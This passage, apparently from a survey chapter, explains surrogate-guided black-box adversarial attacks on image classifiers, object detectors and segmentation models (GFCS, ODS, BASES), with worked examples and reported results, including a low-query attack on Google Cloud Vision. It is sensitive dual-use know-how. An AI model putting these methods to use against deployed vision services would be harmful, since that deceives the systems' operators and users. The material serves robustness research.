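The rank cannot exceed the number of rows, which is 1,000 for an ImageNet classifier. For Inception-v3, the nullity is therefore at least 268,203 − 1,000 = 267,203. More than 99.6% of the dimensions of the image space have no first-order effect on any class score, so when an attacker picks directions at random, most of each step has little effect on the scores.

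The theorem also applies to the victim model, but the attacker cannot compute the victim's Jacobian. GFCS uses a surrogate's coimage instead of the victim's and relies on the two overlapping. The theorem doesn't establish how much they overlap, so this has to be measured experimentally.

### Output diversified sampling

To draw a direction from the coimage, GFCS uses output diversified sampling (ODS), the method that Tashiro and colleagues introduced. For each attempt, the attacker picks a surrogate f at random, draws a weight for each class independently and uniformly between −1 and 1, and computes

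d(x, f, w) = ∇(w·f(x)) / ‖∇(w·f(x))‖ = Jᵀw / ‖Jᵀw‖

where w is the list of weights and the gradient is with respect to the image. This takes one backward pass through the surrogate, because the attacker differentiates a single weighted sum and never needs the full Jacobian.

*Diversity Matters When Learning From Ensembles* (2021) describes the idea as a search for the direction that makes the network's output most similar to a random vector. The formula does this because, under the linear approximation, a step δ changes the weighted sum by w·Jδ, and among all steps of a given length, the one along d makes this change largest. Each random w therefore specifies a different pattern of changes in the class scores, and d is the most efficient direction for producing that pattern on the surrogate.

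The normalised gradient of the margin loss is a special case of the formula, with a weight of 1 on the runner-up class, −1 on the original class and 0 on all the others. The gradient of the targeted loss, which is the logarithm of the target class's probability, corresponds to a weight of 1 − p_t on the target class and −p_c on every other class c, where the p's are the surrogate's probabilities. Both stages of GFCS therefore search the same space. The attacker uses the weights implied by the loss in the gradient stage and random weights after a stall.

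The stalled attack from the previous section shows how this can help. The victim's loss was −2.0, its gradient was (0.6, 0.8, 0), and surrogate A could propose only (0, 0, 1), which had no effect. Suppose A's three class-score gradients are (1, 0, −1) for the original class, (1, 0, 1) for the runner-up and (0, 1, 0) for a third class. The margin gradient is the runner-up's minus the original's, or (0, 0, 2), so the shared first component cancels and the third class is left out. If the random weights are 0.6, 0.2 and −0.8, the combination is (0.8, −0.8, −0.4), which has length 1.2 and normalises to about (0.67, −0.67, −0.33). Its cosine with the victim's gradient is about −0.13. Adding it lowers the loss to −2.13, but subtracting it raises the loss to −1.87, so the attack makes progress again after two queries.

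### What the smaller search space gains

Suppose that the victim's gradient lay entirely within the surrogate's 1,000-dimensional coimage and that coimage directions were spread evenly through it. The average absolute cosine would be √(2/(1,000π)), or about 0.025. A random direction in all 268,203 dimensions has an average of 0.0015, about 16 times less. In reality only part of the victim's gradient lies in the coimage, and the advantage shrinks with the square root of that share of its squared length. It disappears when the share falls to 1,000/268,203, or about 0.4%. So the two networks can differ a great deal before a random direction becomes the better choice. (ODS doesn't spread directions evenly, because it favours those to which the surrogate responds strongly. This helps if the victim responds strongly to them too.)

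In the most direct test of coimage directions against fixed ones, Tashiro and colleagues replaced SimBA's DCT waves with ODS directions and kept its step length of 0.2. They attacked a ResNet-50 on 300 ImageNet images, using four surrogates. The average number of queries fell from 909 to 242 in untargeted attacks and from 7,114 to 3,503 in targeted ones. The median perturbation was about half as long in both cases. These attacks used coimage directions throughout, so they didn't separately test images where the loss gradient had already failed. Still, the results make coimage directions a better first guess for a fallback than fixed ones.

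Random weights also seem to keep helping after the margin's two-class weights stop. Tashiro and colleagues compared the two in an attack that uses only the victim's top label. After 1,000 queries, the median untargeted perturbations were almost the same length, 7.65 with two-class weights and 7.57 with random ones. After 10,000 queries, they were 2.01 and 0.57. The two-class version was slightly ahead very early on, then levelled off. Tashiro and colleagues think this is because two-class directions approximate the loss gradient well but vary too little. This result is a good argument for the order of the two stages in GFCS, though it comes from a different kind of attack.

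Searching the coimage can also be a poor choice. When Tashiro and colleagues trained their surrogates on 100 other ImageNet classes, the ODS version of SimBA still beat the DCT version in untargeted attacks, needing 491 queries against 909. In targeted attacks it needed about as many queries (6,925 against 7,114) and succeeded less often (94.7% against 97.0%). ODS with an ordinary surrogate also succeeded less often than DCT against a victim trained to resist adversarial examples (80% against 89%). Tashiro and colleagues suspect that a search confined to the coimage can get trapped where no direction in it helps, and suggest switching temporarily to random sampling after many failures in a row. GFCS has no second fallback, so if coimage directions keep failing, it keeps drawing them until the query budget runs out.

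### Lord and colleagues' criticism of SWITCH-RGF

Lord and colleagues acknowledge that SWITCH resembles their attack, since it also gives priority to the surrogate's gradient in a SimBA-like search. They object that after a failure, SWITCH-RGF estimates a gradient in the full image space, the same problem that made early score-based attacks need so many queries. They think this explains the "dramatic difference in result quality" between the two methods.

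The dimension argument is sound, and the TinyImageNet results above agree with it. But Lord and colleagues did not include SWITCH-RGF in their experiments, and the two papers use different datasets, victims and norm bounds. GFCS also has a larger surrogate pool in some experiments and uses the victim's ranking to choose the classes in its margin. Running GFCS with a random estimate as its fallback and changing nothing else would show how much of the gap is due to the fallback.

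### The attack without its fallback

Lord and colleagues tested GFCS without a fallback, so the attack ended at the first stall. They ran untargeted attacks on 2,000 ImageNet images per victim model, with either ResNet-152 as the only surrogate or a pool of four (VGG-19, ResNet-34, DenseNet-121 and MobileNet-v2). The table shows the success rates.

| Surrogates | Victim model | Full GFCS | Loss gradients only |
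|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | VGG-16 | 99.90% | 58.55% |
| 1 | ResNet-50 | 99.85% | 75.90% |
| 1 | Inception-v3 | 98.60% | 38.25% |
| 4 | VGG-16 | 100% | 98.65% |
| 4 | ResNet-50 | 99.95% | 96.50% |
| 4 | Inception-v3 | 99.40% | 80.20% |

The fallback is essential with one surrogate. With four, it matters much less for attacks on VGG-16 and ResNet-50, but attacks on Inception-v3 still lose almost 20 percentage points without it. Adding surrogates and using the fallback partly substitute for each other, since both give the attacker more directions to try on the same image.

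Lord and colleagues write that the attack seldom reaches the fallback. The ablation supports this for two of the three victim models when the pool has four surrogates, but not for Inception-v3 with one surrogate. With a single surrogate, the gradient stage has no randomness, so an image that stalls in the ablation also stalls in the full attack. About 62% of the Inception-v3 images therefore needed the fallback at least once, unless many of the failures came from running out of queries.

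An attack that needs the fallback may not rely on it heavily. The median Inception-v3 attack with one surrogate took 18 queries, so for many images the fallback can have used only a handful. Removing the fallback left the median unchanged at 6 queries on VGG-16 and 4 on ResNet-50, because the attack never stalls on a typical image.

### Where the queries go

Lord and colleagues also counted how many queries each successful attack used on loss gradients and how many on coimage directions. In untargeted attacks, many images needed between 1 and 10 queries, all or almost all of them on loss gradients. The remaining images were far fewer with four surrogates than with one. For these images, the attack typically used about ten times as many queries on coimage directions as on loss gradients.

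When the attack stalls on an image with one surrogate, each return to the gradient stage uses at least two queries before the next stall. Ten times as many coimage queries as gradient queries therefore means at least 20 coimage queries between stalls, or about ten directions tried in both signs before one works. If the victim's loss were linear, almost every direction would work in one sign or the other, so curvature probably explains why so many of these long steps fail. Projection back inside the norm bound may also cancel some of the gain.

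Targeted attacks rely on the fallback more. Lord and colleagues attacked 1,000 images with four surrogates and found that more images needed some coimage directions than needed none, though loss gradients alone were enough for what they call a large minority. They say the targeted attack would fail most of the time without the fallback. This fits the weaker transfer of targeted attacks generally.

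### A fixed basis learned from adversarial examples

Unlike pixels and waves, coimage directions come from a trained network, and the attacker recomputes them for each image. Lord and colleagues tested whether this recomputation matters, or whether an attacker could learn a good set of adversarial directions in advance and use it on every image.

Earlier research gave some reason to think so. It had found "universal" perturbations, single patterns that fool a network on many images, so at least some of a network's weaknesses don't depend on the image. Guo and colleagues had also suggested that a better choice of fixed directions might improve SimBA.

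Lord and colleagues called their version SimBA-PCA, after principal component analysis. They used the gradients of random class scores to generate adversarial perturbations for a sample of images, and made each perturbation a column of a matrix. A singular value decomposition of the matrix gave a list of perpendicular directions, ordered so that the first few reproduce the perturbations as accurately as any set of that size could. The attacker tries the directions in order, using SimBA's usual plus-or-minus test.

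These learned directions worked much better than single pixels. They also beat directions built the same way from ordinary images, so they captured more than how photographs typically vary. But they did no better overall than the DCT waves, which were sometimes slightly ahead. GFCS needed far fewer queries than any of them.

Lord and colleagues conclude that DCT waves, with a well-chosen number of frequencies, are about as good as a single fixed set of directions can be in this kind of search. A surrogate has the advantage that its gradients depend on the current image. A direction that works on a photograph of a dog may do nothing for a photograph of a bus, and an attacker with a fixed list has to use queries to find out which directions work.

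They also argue that surrogates are probably necessary for this level of performance. The experiment supports that claim less strongly. It rules out one way of learning a fixed basis, but an attacker might obtain image-specific directions in other ways, such as by training a generator to produce them. It also compares fixed directions with all of GFCS, including its loss gradients, so it doesn't measure the value of the coimage fallback alone. The comparison of ODS and DCT directions within SimBA is better evidence of that value.

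### A safer version of the fallback

GFCS fails on slightly more images than some other attacks. On Inception-v3 with one surrogate, it failed on 28 of the 2,000 images (1.40%), while ODS-RGF, which averages several coimage probes into a gradient estimate before each step, failed on one. Lord and colleagues attribute these failures to GFCS's fallback, SimBA-ODS, a trial-step search that failed on 1.50% of the images when run alone with the same step length. They accept that using ODS-RGF instead would probably reduce the failures and would still count as a form of GFCS, since the directions would still come from the coimage. They chose trial steps because these are simpler to implement.

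The linear model suggests that the attacker would face a tradeoff between queries and distance. The calculation again assumes that the victim's gradient lies wholly in a 1,000-dimensional coimage and that directions are spread evenly through it. Ten queries allow about 6.7 trial steps, which together gain about 0.17 times the product of the step length and the gradient's length. Averaging ten probes gives an estimate whose cosine with the gradient is about 0.10, so a single step along it gains only about 0.10 times that product. Trial steps therefore gain more per query. But they are nearly perpendicular to one another, so the image ends up about 2.6 step lengths from where it started, compared with one for the estimate, which gains about 50% more per unit of distance.

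The norm bound limits how far an attack can move from the original image. An attacker taking perpendicular steps of length 2.0 reaches the Inception-v3 bound of 16.4 after about 67 steps, and the tighter bound of 5.0 that some experiments use for smaller images after about six. Lord and colleagues repeated their attacks on VGG-16 and ResNet-50 with this tighter bound. With one surrogate, both GFCS and SimBA-ODS levelled off at a slightly lower success rate than some competitors, including ODS-RGF. GFCS still succeeded on more images than any competitor at low query counts.

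## Searching over the weights of a surrogate ensemble

In GFCS and SWITCH, the attacker builds up a perturbation in small steps and checks each step against the victim's scores. In BASES (Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search), the attacker computes a whole perturbation on several surrogates together before querying the victim. If the perturbation fails, the attacker changes the surrogates' weights and computes another. With 20 surrogates, the attacker searches over 20 weights instead of every pixel value. *BlackboxBench* credits the method's low query counts to this small search space.

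### Two nested loops

The attacker gives each of N surrogates an ensemble weight w_i. The weights are non-negative and add up to 1. For any given weights, an inner loop looks for the image that minimises the weighted sum of the surrogates' losses:

x*(w) = the image x′ that minimises Σ w_i L_i(x′), subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r

Here x is the clean image and r is the norm bound. BASES uses the sign convention in which the attacker wants every loss to fall. Cai and colleagues call the inner loop the "perturbation machine", but it is an ordinary white-box attack, which is possible because the attacker holds the surrogates in full. Under the l-infinity bound, each step changes the perturbation δ as follows:

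δ ← clip(δ − λ · sign(Σ w_i ∇L_i(x + δ)))

where λ is the step size and the clipping keeps every number within r of its original value. After a fixed number of steps, the attacker sends the resulting image to the victim model. The outer loop then searches for the weights that give the lowest victim loss:

minimise L_v(x*(w)) over w

The inner loop uses gradients from the surrogates only, while the outer loop queries the victim once for each set of weights and uses only the scores it returns.

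Every image that BASES sends to the victim model is therefore a complete transfer attack, as strong as the surrogates can make it within the norm bound, and BASES makes progress between queries by updating the ensemble weights. GFCS updates the image itself, so its first few queries are only a step or two away from the clean image.

*Consistency Sensitivity Guided Ensemble Black Box Adversarial Attacks in Low Dimensional Spaces* (Yuan, 2021) used an earlier form of this idea. It approximates the victim model with a learned linear combination of surrogates and trains the surrogates on the query results. BASES is simpler because it keeps the surrogates fixed and only needs the weighted ensemble to produce an image that fools the victim model, not to imitate that model.

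### Probabilities, scores or losses

There are three obvious places to apply the weights. For a targeted attack, let p_i be the probability that surrogate i gives the target class. The attacker could minimise any of the following:

- Weighted probabilities: −log(Σ w_i p_i)
- Weighted scores (logits): add up the surrogates' class scores with the weights, convert the totals to probabilities, and take −log of the target's probability
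- Weighted losses: Σ w_i · (−log p_i)

Cai and colleagues use weighted losses, and the formulas give good reasons to prefer them. Differentiating the first option gives

gradient = Σ s_i · ∇(−log p_i), where s_i = w_i p_i / Σ_j w_j p_j

so each surrogate's influence depends on its probability as well as its weight. Take two surrogates with equal weights, one of which already gives the target a probability of 0.9 while the other gives it 0.01. The first gets 98.9% of the influence and the second gets 1.1%. The attacker would spend most of each step on a surrogate that the image already fools. With weighted losses, both count for exactly half, and the gradient of −log p is usually larger for the surrogate that still resists.

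With weighted scores, a network whose scores spread widely can dominate the total even if its weight is modest. The surrogates also need the same list of classes, because otherwise their scores can't be added. Losses are single numbers, so an attacker can add them even when the models produce different kinds of output. This matters later, when the ensemble contains object detectors.

### Changing one weight at a time

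The outer loop is coordinate descent, which means changing one number at a time and keeping what helps. The attacker chooses a weight step η and proceeds as follows:

1. Give every surrogate the weight 1/N, run the inner loop and query the victim model.
2. Take the next surrogate in a fixed order. Add η to its weight, divide all the weights by their new total, run the inner loop and query the result.
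3. Go back to the weights from before step 2, subtract η instead, and do the same.
4. Keep whichever of the two sets of weights gave the lower victim loss, then return to step 2 for the next surrogate. After the last one, start again with the first.

The attack ends as soon as any query succeeds.

With three surrogates and η = 0.1, all the weights start at 1/3. Raising the first weight by η gives 0.433 and a total of 1.1, and dividing by the total gives (0.394, 0.303, 0.303). Lowering it by η instead gives 0.233 and a total of 0.9, so the weights become (0.259, 0.370, 0.370).

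The toy example from the earlier sections shows how such small changes can add up. The victim's gradient was (0.6, 0.8, 0), and surrogates A, B and C proposed the directions (0, 0, 1), (−1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). With the sign convention of BASES, the victim's loss starts at 2.0 and the attack succeeds when it falls below 0. Suppose the perturbation can have an l2 length of up to 6. Because the losses are linear, the exact solution to the inner loop is to move 6 units in the direction of the weighted sum of the three directions. The victim's loss is then 2.0 minus 6 times the cosine between that sum and the victim's gradient.

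| Query | Change | Weights of A, B and C | Cosine | Victim's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | equal weights | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.12 | 1.31 |
| 2 | raise A | 0.394, 0.303, 0.303 | 0.10 | 1.38 |
| 3 | lower A, kept | 0.259, 0.370, 0.370 | 0.13 | 1.24 |
| 4 | raise B | 0.236, 0.428, 0.337 | 0.02 | 1.87 |
| 5 | lower B, kept | 0.288, 0.300, 0.412 | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| 6 | raise C, success | 0.262, 0.273, 0.465 | 0.35 | −0.08 |

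The attack succeeds on the sixth query. Only the change to the weight of B, whose direction was pulling the perturbation the wrong way, had much effect. Lowering A's weight at query 3 slightly raised B's, because dividing by the total shifts A's lost share to the other two.

With three surrogates, the possible weights form a triangle in which each corner puts all the weight on one model. An attacker could plot the victim's loss as height above this triangle, and in the toy example the lowest point would be at C's corner. Cai and colleagues use similar plots, called loss landscapes, to illustrate the search on real networks.

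One pass over an ensemble of N surrogates takes 1 + 2N queries, one for the equal weights and two for each surrogate. With 20 surrogates, the first pass ends at query 41. The order of the surrogates can affect the query count. If the only surrogate that resembles the victim model is the last of 20, the attacker doesn't raise its weight until query 40.

### Keeping a worse candidate

In the pseudocode published by Cai and colleagues, the attacker compares the two candidates with each other and keeps the better one, even if it doesn't improve on the current weights. GFCS accepts only steps that improve the victim's loss, so BASES is closer to SWITCH in this respect.

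Two features of BASES limit the harm from the looser rule here. The attacker moves to a different weight after each update, so they don't immediately face the same two failed candidates again. They also stop at the first success, so the search doesn't need to end on its best weights. Still, the victim's loss can rise during the search, and several bad updates in a row could lead away from a promising set of weights. Comparing both candidates with the current loss would require no extra queries, because the attacker already has that number.

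### What the weights can reach

Since the weights can't be negative, a BASES attacker can at most ignore a misleading surrogate by giving it zero weight. In the toy example, a GFCS attacker can step backwards along B, which BASES doesn't allow. The best BASES can do is put all the weight on C, which gives a cosine of 0.8.

A small change in the weights also changes only a small part of the perturbation. Under the l-infinity bound, the inner loop uses only the sign of the weighted gradient at each position, and the weights can change that sign only where the surrogates' gradients differ in sign. Suppose three surrogate gradients were independent, equally large and normally distributed. All three would have the same sign at a quarter of the positions. Raising one weight from 0.333 to 0.394 would reverse the first step at about 4% of positions, and the first steps with that weight raised and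 lowered would differ from each other at about 9%. Later steps can widen the gap, because the two images now differ and so do their gradients.

The weights also change slowly. Even if every update in the toy example continued to favour C, its weight would be only 0.78 after three passes, or 19 queries. With 20 surrogates, it takes 41 queries to change each weight once. The step has to be smaller too, because each weight starts at 0.05 and subtracting 0.1 would make it negative. The attacker therefore spends the first few dozen queries mostly trying variations on an equally weighted ensemble.

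Cai and colleagues tested whether a better search would help by replacing the queries with the exact gradient of the victim's loss, which a real black-box attacker couldn't compute. The query-based search did about as well as the exact gradient. This suggests that coordinate descent is good enough, and that the main limit on the attack is the range of images the surrogates can produce.

### The cost in computation

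Each query requires a full run of the inner loop, and every step of that loop needs a gradient from every surrogate. Ten steps with 20 surrogates, for instance, would take 200 gradient computations per query. GFCS needs at most one new gradient per query, and none when the attacker tries the opposite sign.

Cai and colleagues measured the time per query on their GPU. The last two columns show that time multiplied by the number of queries in one full pass over the weights.

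| Surrogates | Seconds per query | Queries in one pass | Time for one pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.4 | 9 | 22 seconds |
| 10 | 9.6 | 21 | 3.4 minutes |
| 20 | 18 | 41 | 12.3 minutes |

The time per query and the number of queries in a pass both grow roughly in proportion to the number of surrogates, so the time for a pass grows roughly with the square of that number.

Money is a weak reason to save queries in this way. At Google's 2019 price, a query costs 0.15 cents. If a GPU rents for a dollar an hour, 18 seconds of computation costs half a cent, over three times as much. A better reason is that a service may limit how many images a user can send, or check for suspicious series of similar images.

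### Victims that return only a label

An attacker who sees only the victim's top label can't run the outer loop, because after two failed queries they can't tell whether raising or lowering the weight brought the attack closer to success.

Cai and colleagues get around this with a stand-in victim, a model whose scores the attacker can read. The attacker runs BASES against the stand-in, saves the images it produces, and sends them to the real victim one at a time until the victim's label changes. This can work because each image is already a complete attempt. Replaying the early steps of a GFCS attack would make much less sense, since most of those images barely differ from the original image.

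Cai and colleagues describe the saved images as highly transferable. The weights used to make them suit the stand-in, but different weights might work better on the real victim model. How much the replay helps therefore depends partly on how similar the two models are and partly on having several different images to try.

### A commercial service

Google Cloud Vision was a more realistic test because Google doesn't publish the network or its training data. It does return confidence scores, so the attacker can use the ordinary form of BASES. Cai and colleagues report an untargeted success rate of 91%, with an average of 2.9 queries per image, which cost less than half a cent at the 2019 price. They also released a randomly chosen set of the images with Google's responses.

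The result partly counters the objection that surrogate attacks work only when attacker and victim share a training set. The attack also needed little searching. On a typical image it ended after about three queries, which is enough to try the equal weights and then both changes to the first weight.

The 91% success rate on Cloud Vision is harder to interpret than one on ImageNet. Cloud Vision's labels don't match ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and several of them can correctly describe the same photograph. The attack was untargeted, so it only had to make the answer wrong, and the figure is more impressive if the answer had to change a lot to count as wrong.

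### Object detectors and unequal losses

An object detector draws a box around each object in an image and gives it a class and a confidence score. Cai and colleagues included detectors in the BASES paper as evidence that the method works for other tasks. The outer loop needs no changes because it only requires some loss for the victim model.

A follow-up by Cai, Tan and Asif (2023), *Ensemble-based Blackbox Attacks on Dense Prediction*, found that one surrogate can dominate the inner loop when the models' losses differ in size. Dense prediction covers tasks such as detection and pixel-by-pixel labelling, where the output is much larger than a single class. Image classifiers mostly share one loss function, so their losses have similar sizes, but detectors use different ones. In targeted attacks, the loss of YOLOv3, a widely used detector, was nearly 60 times as large as that of another, Faster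 R-CNN, so YOLOv3 determined almost the whole perturbation even when the two had equal weights.

The remedy is to start from balanced weights:

w_i = (average loss over all surrogates) / L_i

If the two losses are 60 and 1, the average is 30.5 and the weights are 0.51 and 30.5. Each weight times its loss is 30.5, so both surrogates contribute equally. These weights don't add up to 1, but that makes no difference in the inner loop, where multiplying every weight by the same number leaves the sign of the weighted gradient unchanged. Balancing requires no queries because the attacker can compute all the losses on their own machine.

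The main experiment used Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 as surrogates and five other detectors as victims. The attacker picked one object in each of 500 photographs from Pascal VOC, a standard detection dataset, and tried to make the victim model report it as a class that the model hadn't found anywhere in the picture. No pixel value could change by more than 10 on the 0–255 scale, and the attacker had five queries. The last column of the table is the mean success rate over the five victims.

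| Balanced start | Weight search | Faster R-CNN (surrogate) | YOLOv3 (surrogate) | Mean over victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 27.9% | 91.5% | 9.8% |
| no | yes | 61.4% | 99.4% | 24.2% |
| yes | no | 71.1% | 85.7% | 27.9% |
| yes | yes | 86.0% | 96.9% | 48.7% |

The second row is equivalent to BASES. With five queries of feedback, it did slightly worse than balanced weights with no feedback. This fits the slow movement of the weights described above, since a few small changes can't correct a 60-fold imbalance. Starting from balanced weights, the search raised the mean from 27.9% to 48.7%.

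The pattern held with looser norm bounds. When pixel values could change by up to 30, the means in the same order were 19.1%, 48.0%, 48.0% and 76.1%. On photographs from COCO, another detection dataset, all rates were lower, but combining balancing with searching again did about twice as well as either alone.

The result also did not depend on YOLOv3. Cai and colleagues replaced it with Deformable DETR, a detector with a different architecture, and repeated the experiment with a bound of 20. The mean success rate was 9.0% with neither technique and 71.7% with both. The replacement raised success against the victim DETR from 48.0% to 56.0%, evidently because the ensemble now included a closely related model.

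The main competitor, an earlier method called the context-aware attack, used the same two surrogates. It fixed their weights at a ratio of 4 to 1 and used its five queries to try five attack plans. Its mean was 27.2%, almost the same as for balanced weights without a search.

It is less clear why the search helped. An attacker with five queries makes five attempts, and five slightly different images might succeed more often than one even if the attacker ignored the victim's scores when choosing them. Most of the improvement came in the first two queries, and the curve was nearly flat by the tenth. A run with five random sets of weights would separate the value of the feedback from the value of extra attempts, but the table doesn't include one.

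Balancing is also approximate, because it equalises the sizes of the losses, while the inner loop depends on the sizes of their gradients. For example, adding a constant to one surrogate's loss would lower that surrogate's balanced weight without changing its gradient. The results show that loss size is a useful guide for these detectors, though dividing by gradient size would be more direct.

### More surrogates, and attacks that hide objects

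Adding detectors to the ensemble improved results up to a point. At the tightest bound, the mean success rate over the five victims was 28.7% with one surrogate, 48.7% with two, 57.4% with three, 66.3% with four and 67.7% with five. (With one surrogate, there is nothing to weight.)

Cai and colleagues also used the five-surrogate ensemble to hide objects from a detector called ATSS. The detector's mean average precision, a standard accuracy score, fell from 0.54 on clean images to 0.00 within ten queries. For two query-based attacks, they list scores of 0.20 after 3,500 queries (PRFA) and 0.04 after 1,837 (GARSDC). The gap is large, but it is better evidence for the value of starting with five good detectors than for the value of the weight search.

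These attacks were also fairly quick. On an RTX 3090 graphics card, each query against a detector took half a second with two surrogates and one second with five. The code release includes a demonstration video in which attacking each frame separately makes a detector label cars as cows.

### Labelling every pixel

Semantic segmentation models assign a class such as "road" or "building" to each pixel. In untargeted attacks on street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset, the weight search could add little because the surrogate ensemble already removed most of the victims' accuracy without it. Cai and colleagues measured accuracy by mean intersection over union, which compares each predicted region with the correct one. The four victim models scored between 77% and 79% on clean images. Attacks using six surrogates and no feedback from the victim lowered the scores to between 3.6% and 4.9%, and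 20 queries lowered them to between 0.9% and 1.6%. The attacks changed each pixel value by at most 8 on the 0–255 scale.

The targeted attack was much harder. The attacker took the class that covered the largest area, often road or building, and tried to make the victim label that whole region as one of the least likely classes. The table shows the share of the region's pixels that changed as intended. All the surrogates used a ResNet-50 as their backbone, the part of the network that extracts features from the image. The victims had various backbones.

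| Victim model and backbone | One surrogate | Five, no feedback | Five, 20 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSPNet, ResNet-50 | 39.2% | 52.2% | 92.9% |
| DeepLabV3, ResNet-50 | 35.0% | 51.8% | 89.0% |
| PSPNet, ResNet-101 | 10.2% | 23.9% | 69.1% |
| DeepLabV3, ResNet-101 | 7.6% | 16.1% | 69.7% |
| PSPNet, ResNeSt | 2.7% | 8.3% | 60.4% |
| PSPNet, MobileNetV2 | 4.0% | 7.8% | 30.2% |

The queries made a large difference here, and the relative gain was greatest where transfer had done worst. Against the ResNeSt victim, 20 queries increased the share about sevenfold. This is the best evidence in the 2023 paper that changing the weights can greatly improve an ensemble that transfers badly. The surrogates' losses were similar in size, so balancing them can't explain the improvement.

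Even so, the search couldn't fully make up for a poor choice of surrogates. Cai and colleagues ran the untargeted attack on Pascal VOC images against a PSPNet with a ResNet-101 backbone. With six ResNet-50 surrogates, the victim still scored 18.1% after 20 queries. With six ResNet-101 surrogates, it scored 12.5% without any feedback and 4.0% after 20 queries. For this victim, matching the backbone lowered the score more than the weight search did. Cai and colleagues list the need for a diverse set of surrogates as a limitation, along with the memory and computing time an ensemble requires. A segmentation query with five surrogates took 5.5 seconds.

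### One perturbation for two tasks

Because the inner loop adds up losses, an ensemble can combine models that perform different tasks. Cai and colleagues combined two detectors with two segmentation models and attacked one victim of each kind, using 500 Cityscapes images. They wanted a single perturbed image to fool both victims in the same way, for example by making the detector classify a car as a traffic light and the segmentation model label the same area as a traffic light.

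Perturbations from an ensemble of only detectors rarely affected the segmentation victim, and those from an ensemble of only segmentation models had almost no success against the detector. An ensemble of both kinds reached success rates of 60% to 70% on both victims when pixel values could change by up to 10, and more than 80% when they could change by up to 20. At the limit of 10, attacking both victims at once was about as successful as attacking each one with an ensemble specialised for its task.

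## Reported results against prior-guided estimators

In 2022, Lord and colleagues claimed that GFCS needs fewer queries than the best existing surrogate-based attacks, at a similar success rate. They also claimed that those attacks "underperform their potential" and can be more complicated than necessary. In the same year, Cai and colleagues claimed that BASES achieves a higher success rate than competing attacks with at least 30 times fewer queries.

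A table of query counts can test the claims about speed for the victim models and settings it covers. Showing that a competing attack's extra components are unnecessary is harder, because a complex attack may perform worse either because those components don't help or because its step size was badly chosen.

Differences in success rate also make the results harder to interpret. Huang and Zhang, who developed TREMBA, argue that query counts need comparing at equal success rates, so they plot success rate against queries. An attack that succeeds on more images with fewer queries is clearly better. If an attack uses fewer queries but fails more often, the choice depends on how many queries the attacker can make.

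### GFCS on ImageNet

Lord and colleagues used the same set-up as in their test without the fallback. They attacked 2,000 correctly classified ImageNet images for each of three victim models, with either ResNet-152 alone or a pool of four models as surrogates. The l2 norm bound was the usual √(0.001·D), and the budget was 10,000 queries per image.

The table gives the median number of queries and, in brackets, the success rate for untargeted attacks. The medians include failed images. Dashes mark missing results, in one case because LeBA's code crashed on ResNet-50. LeBA also can't use more than one surrogate.

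| Attack | VGG-16, one surrogate | ResNet-50, one surrogate | Inception-v3, one surrogate | Inception-v3, four surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA-ODS, default step of 0.2 | 117 (99.45%) | 91.5 (99.65%) | 275 (95.10%) | 227 (96.65%) |
| SimBA-ODS, step of 2.0 | 15 (99.65%) | 11 (99.90%) | 36 (98.50%) | 29 (100%) |
| P-RGF, default settings | 128 (99.95%) | 62 (100%) | 282 (99.25%) | 232 (99.15%) |
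| P-RGF, ODS-RGF's settings | 48 (99.90%) | 16 (99.95%) | 90 (99.00%) | 60 (99.60%) |
| ODS-RGF | 44 (99.95%) | 33 (100%) | 77 (99.95%) | 77 (100%) |
| SimBA++ | 30 (100%) | 5 (100%) | 59 (99.4%) | – |
| LeBA | 8 (100%) | – | 27 (99.45%) | – |
| GFCS | 6 (99.90%) | 4 (99.85%) | 18 (98.60%) | 9 (99.40%) |

GFCS has the lowest median query count in every column. The gap is large against most rivals, but two comparisons are close. On ResNet-50, GFCS needed a median of 4 queries and SimBA++ needed 5, with standard errors of 0.4 and 0.5, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The lead over LeBA is less likely to be due to chance, at about 2.5 standard errors on VGG-16 and 2.7 on Inception-v3 if the errors are independent.

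The success rates are less favourable to GFCS. On Inception-v3 with one surrogate, GFCS failed on 28 of the 2,000 images, while LeBA failed on only 11 but took nine more queries on a typical image. An attacker with a budget of 50 queries would prefer GFCS, but one with thousands of queries to spare would have a reason to prefer LeBA.

Lord and colleagues avoid means because a few very long attacks dominate them. That is sensible, but it also helps GFCS here. If every failure counts as 10,000 queries, the 28 GFCS failures add 140 queries to its mean, while the single ODS-RGF failure adds 5 to its own. GFCS could therefore lose its lead over ODS-RGF on Inception-v3 if the table listed means that included failures, much as SWITCH did on CIFAR-10.

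Lord and colleagues attribute GFCS's failures to its SimBA-ODS fallback, which fits the one-surrogate results. With four surrogates, however, SimBA-ODS on its own, with the same step length, succeeded on all 2,000 images, while GFCS failed on 12. The loss gradients may have moved those 12 images to points from which the fallback couldn't recover.

More surrogates do not always reduce the number of queries. On ResNet-50, all five rival configurations tested with both surrogate sets had higher median query counts with four surrogates than with one. For instance, the median for P-RGF with ODS-RGF's settings rose from 16 queries to 24. The four-model set leaves out ResNet-152, which has the same basic design as ResNet-50, and the other models evidently didn't make up for its absence. Because each median depends heavily on how closely the surrogate resembles the victim, the ranking of attacks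 is more informative than any single median.

### How much the settings explain

SimBA-ODS improved when Lord and colleagues raised its step length from 0.2 to 2.0. Its median query count fell from 117 to 15 on VGG-16, and by a factor of about eight on the other victim models as well. The success rate also rose, so the longer step suited this problem better. At a step length of 0.2, the attack needs ten times as many steps to cover the same distance.

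GFCS's lead over the published version of SimBA-ODS has two parts, one from its longer step and one from its use of loss gradients. At equal step lengths, the attacks differ mainly in that GFCS tries loss gradients first. On VGG-16, the longer step cut the median from 117 to 15, and the loss gradients cut it from 15 to 6. Across the four columns, the longer step reduced the median by a factor of about 8 and the loss gradients by a further factor of 2 to 3, so most of the improvement came from changing one parameter of an existing attack.

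Lord and colleagues take this as support for their thesis, since it suggests that earlier researchers had followed surrogate directions too cautiously. It also means that a comparison with only the default version of SimBA-ODS would have greatly exaggerated the new algorithm's value, so they deserve credit for publishing both versions.

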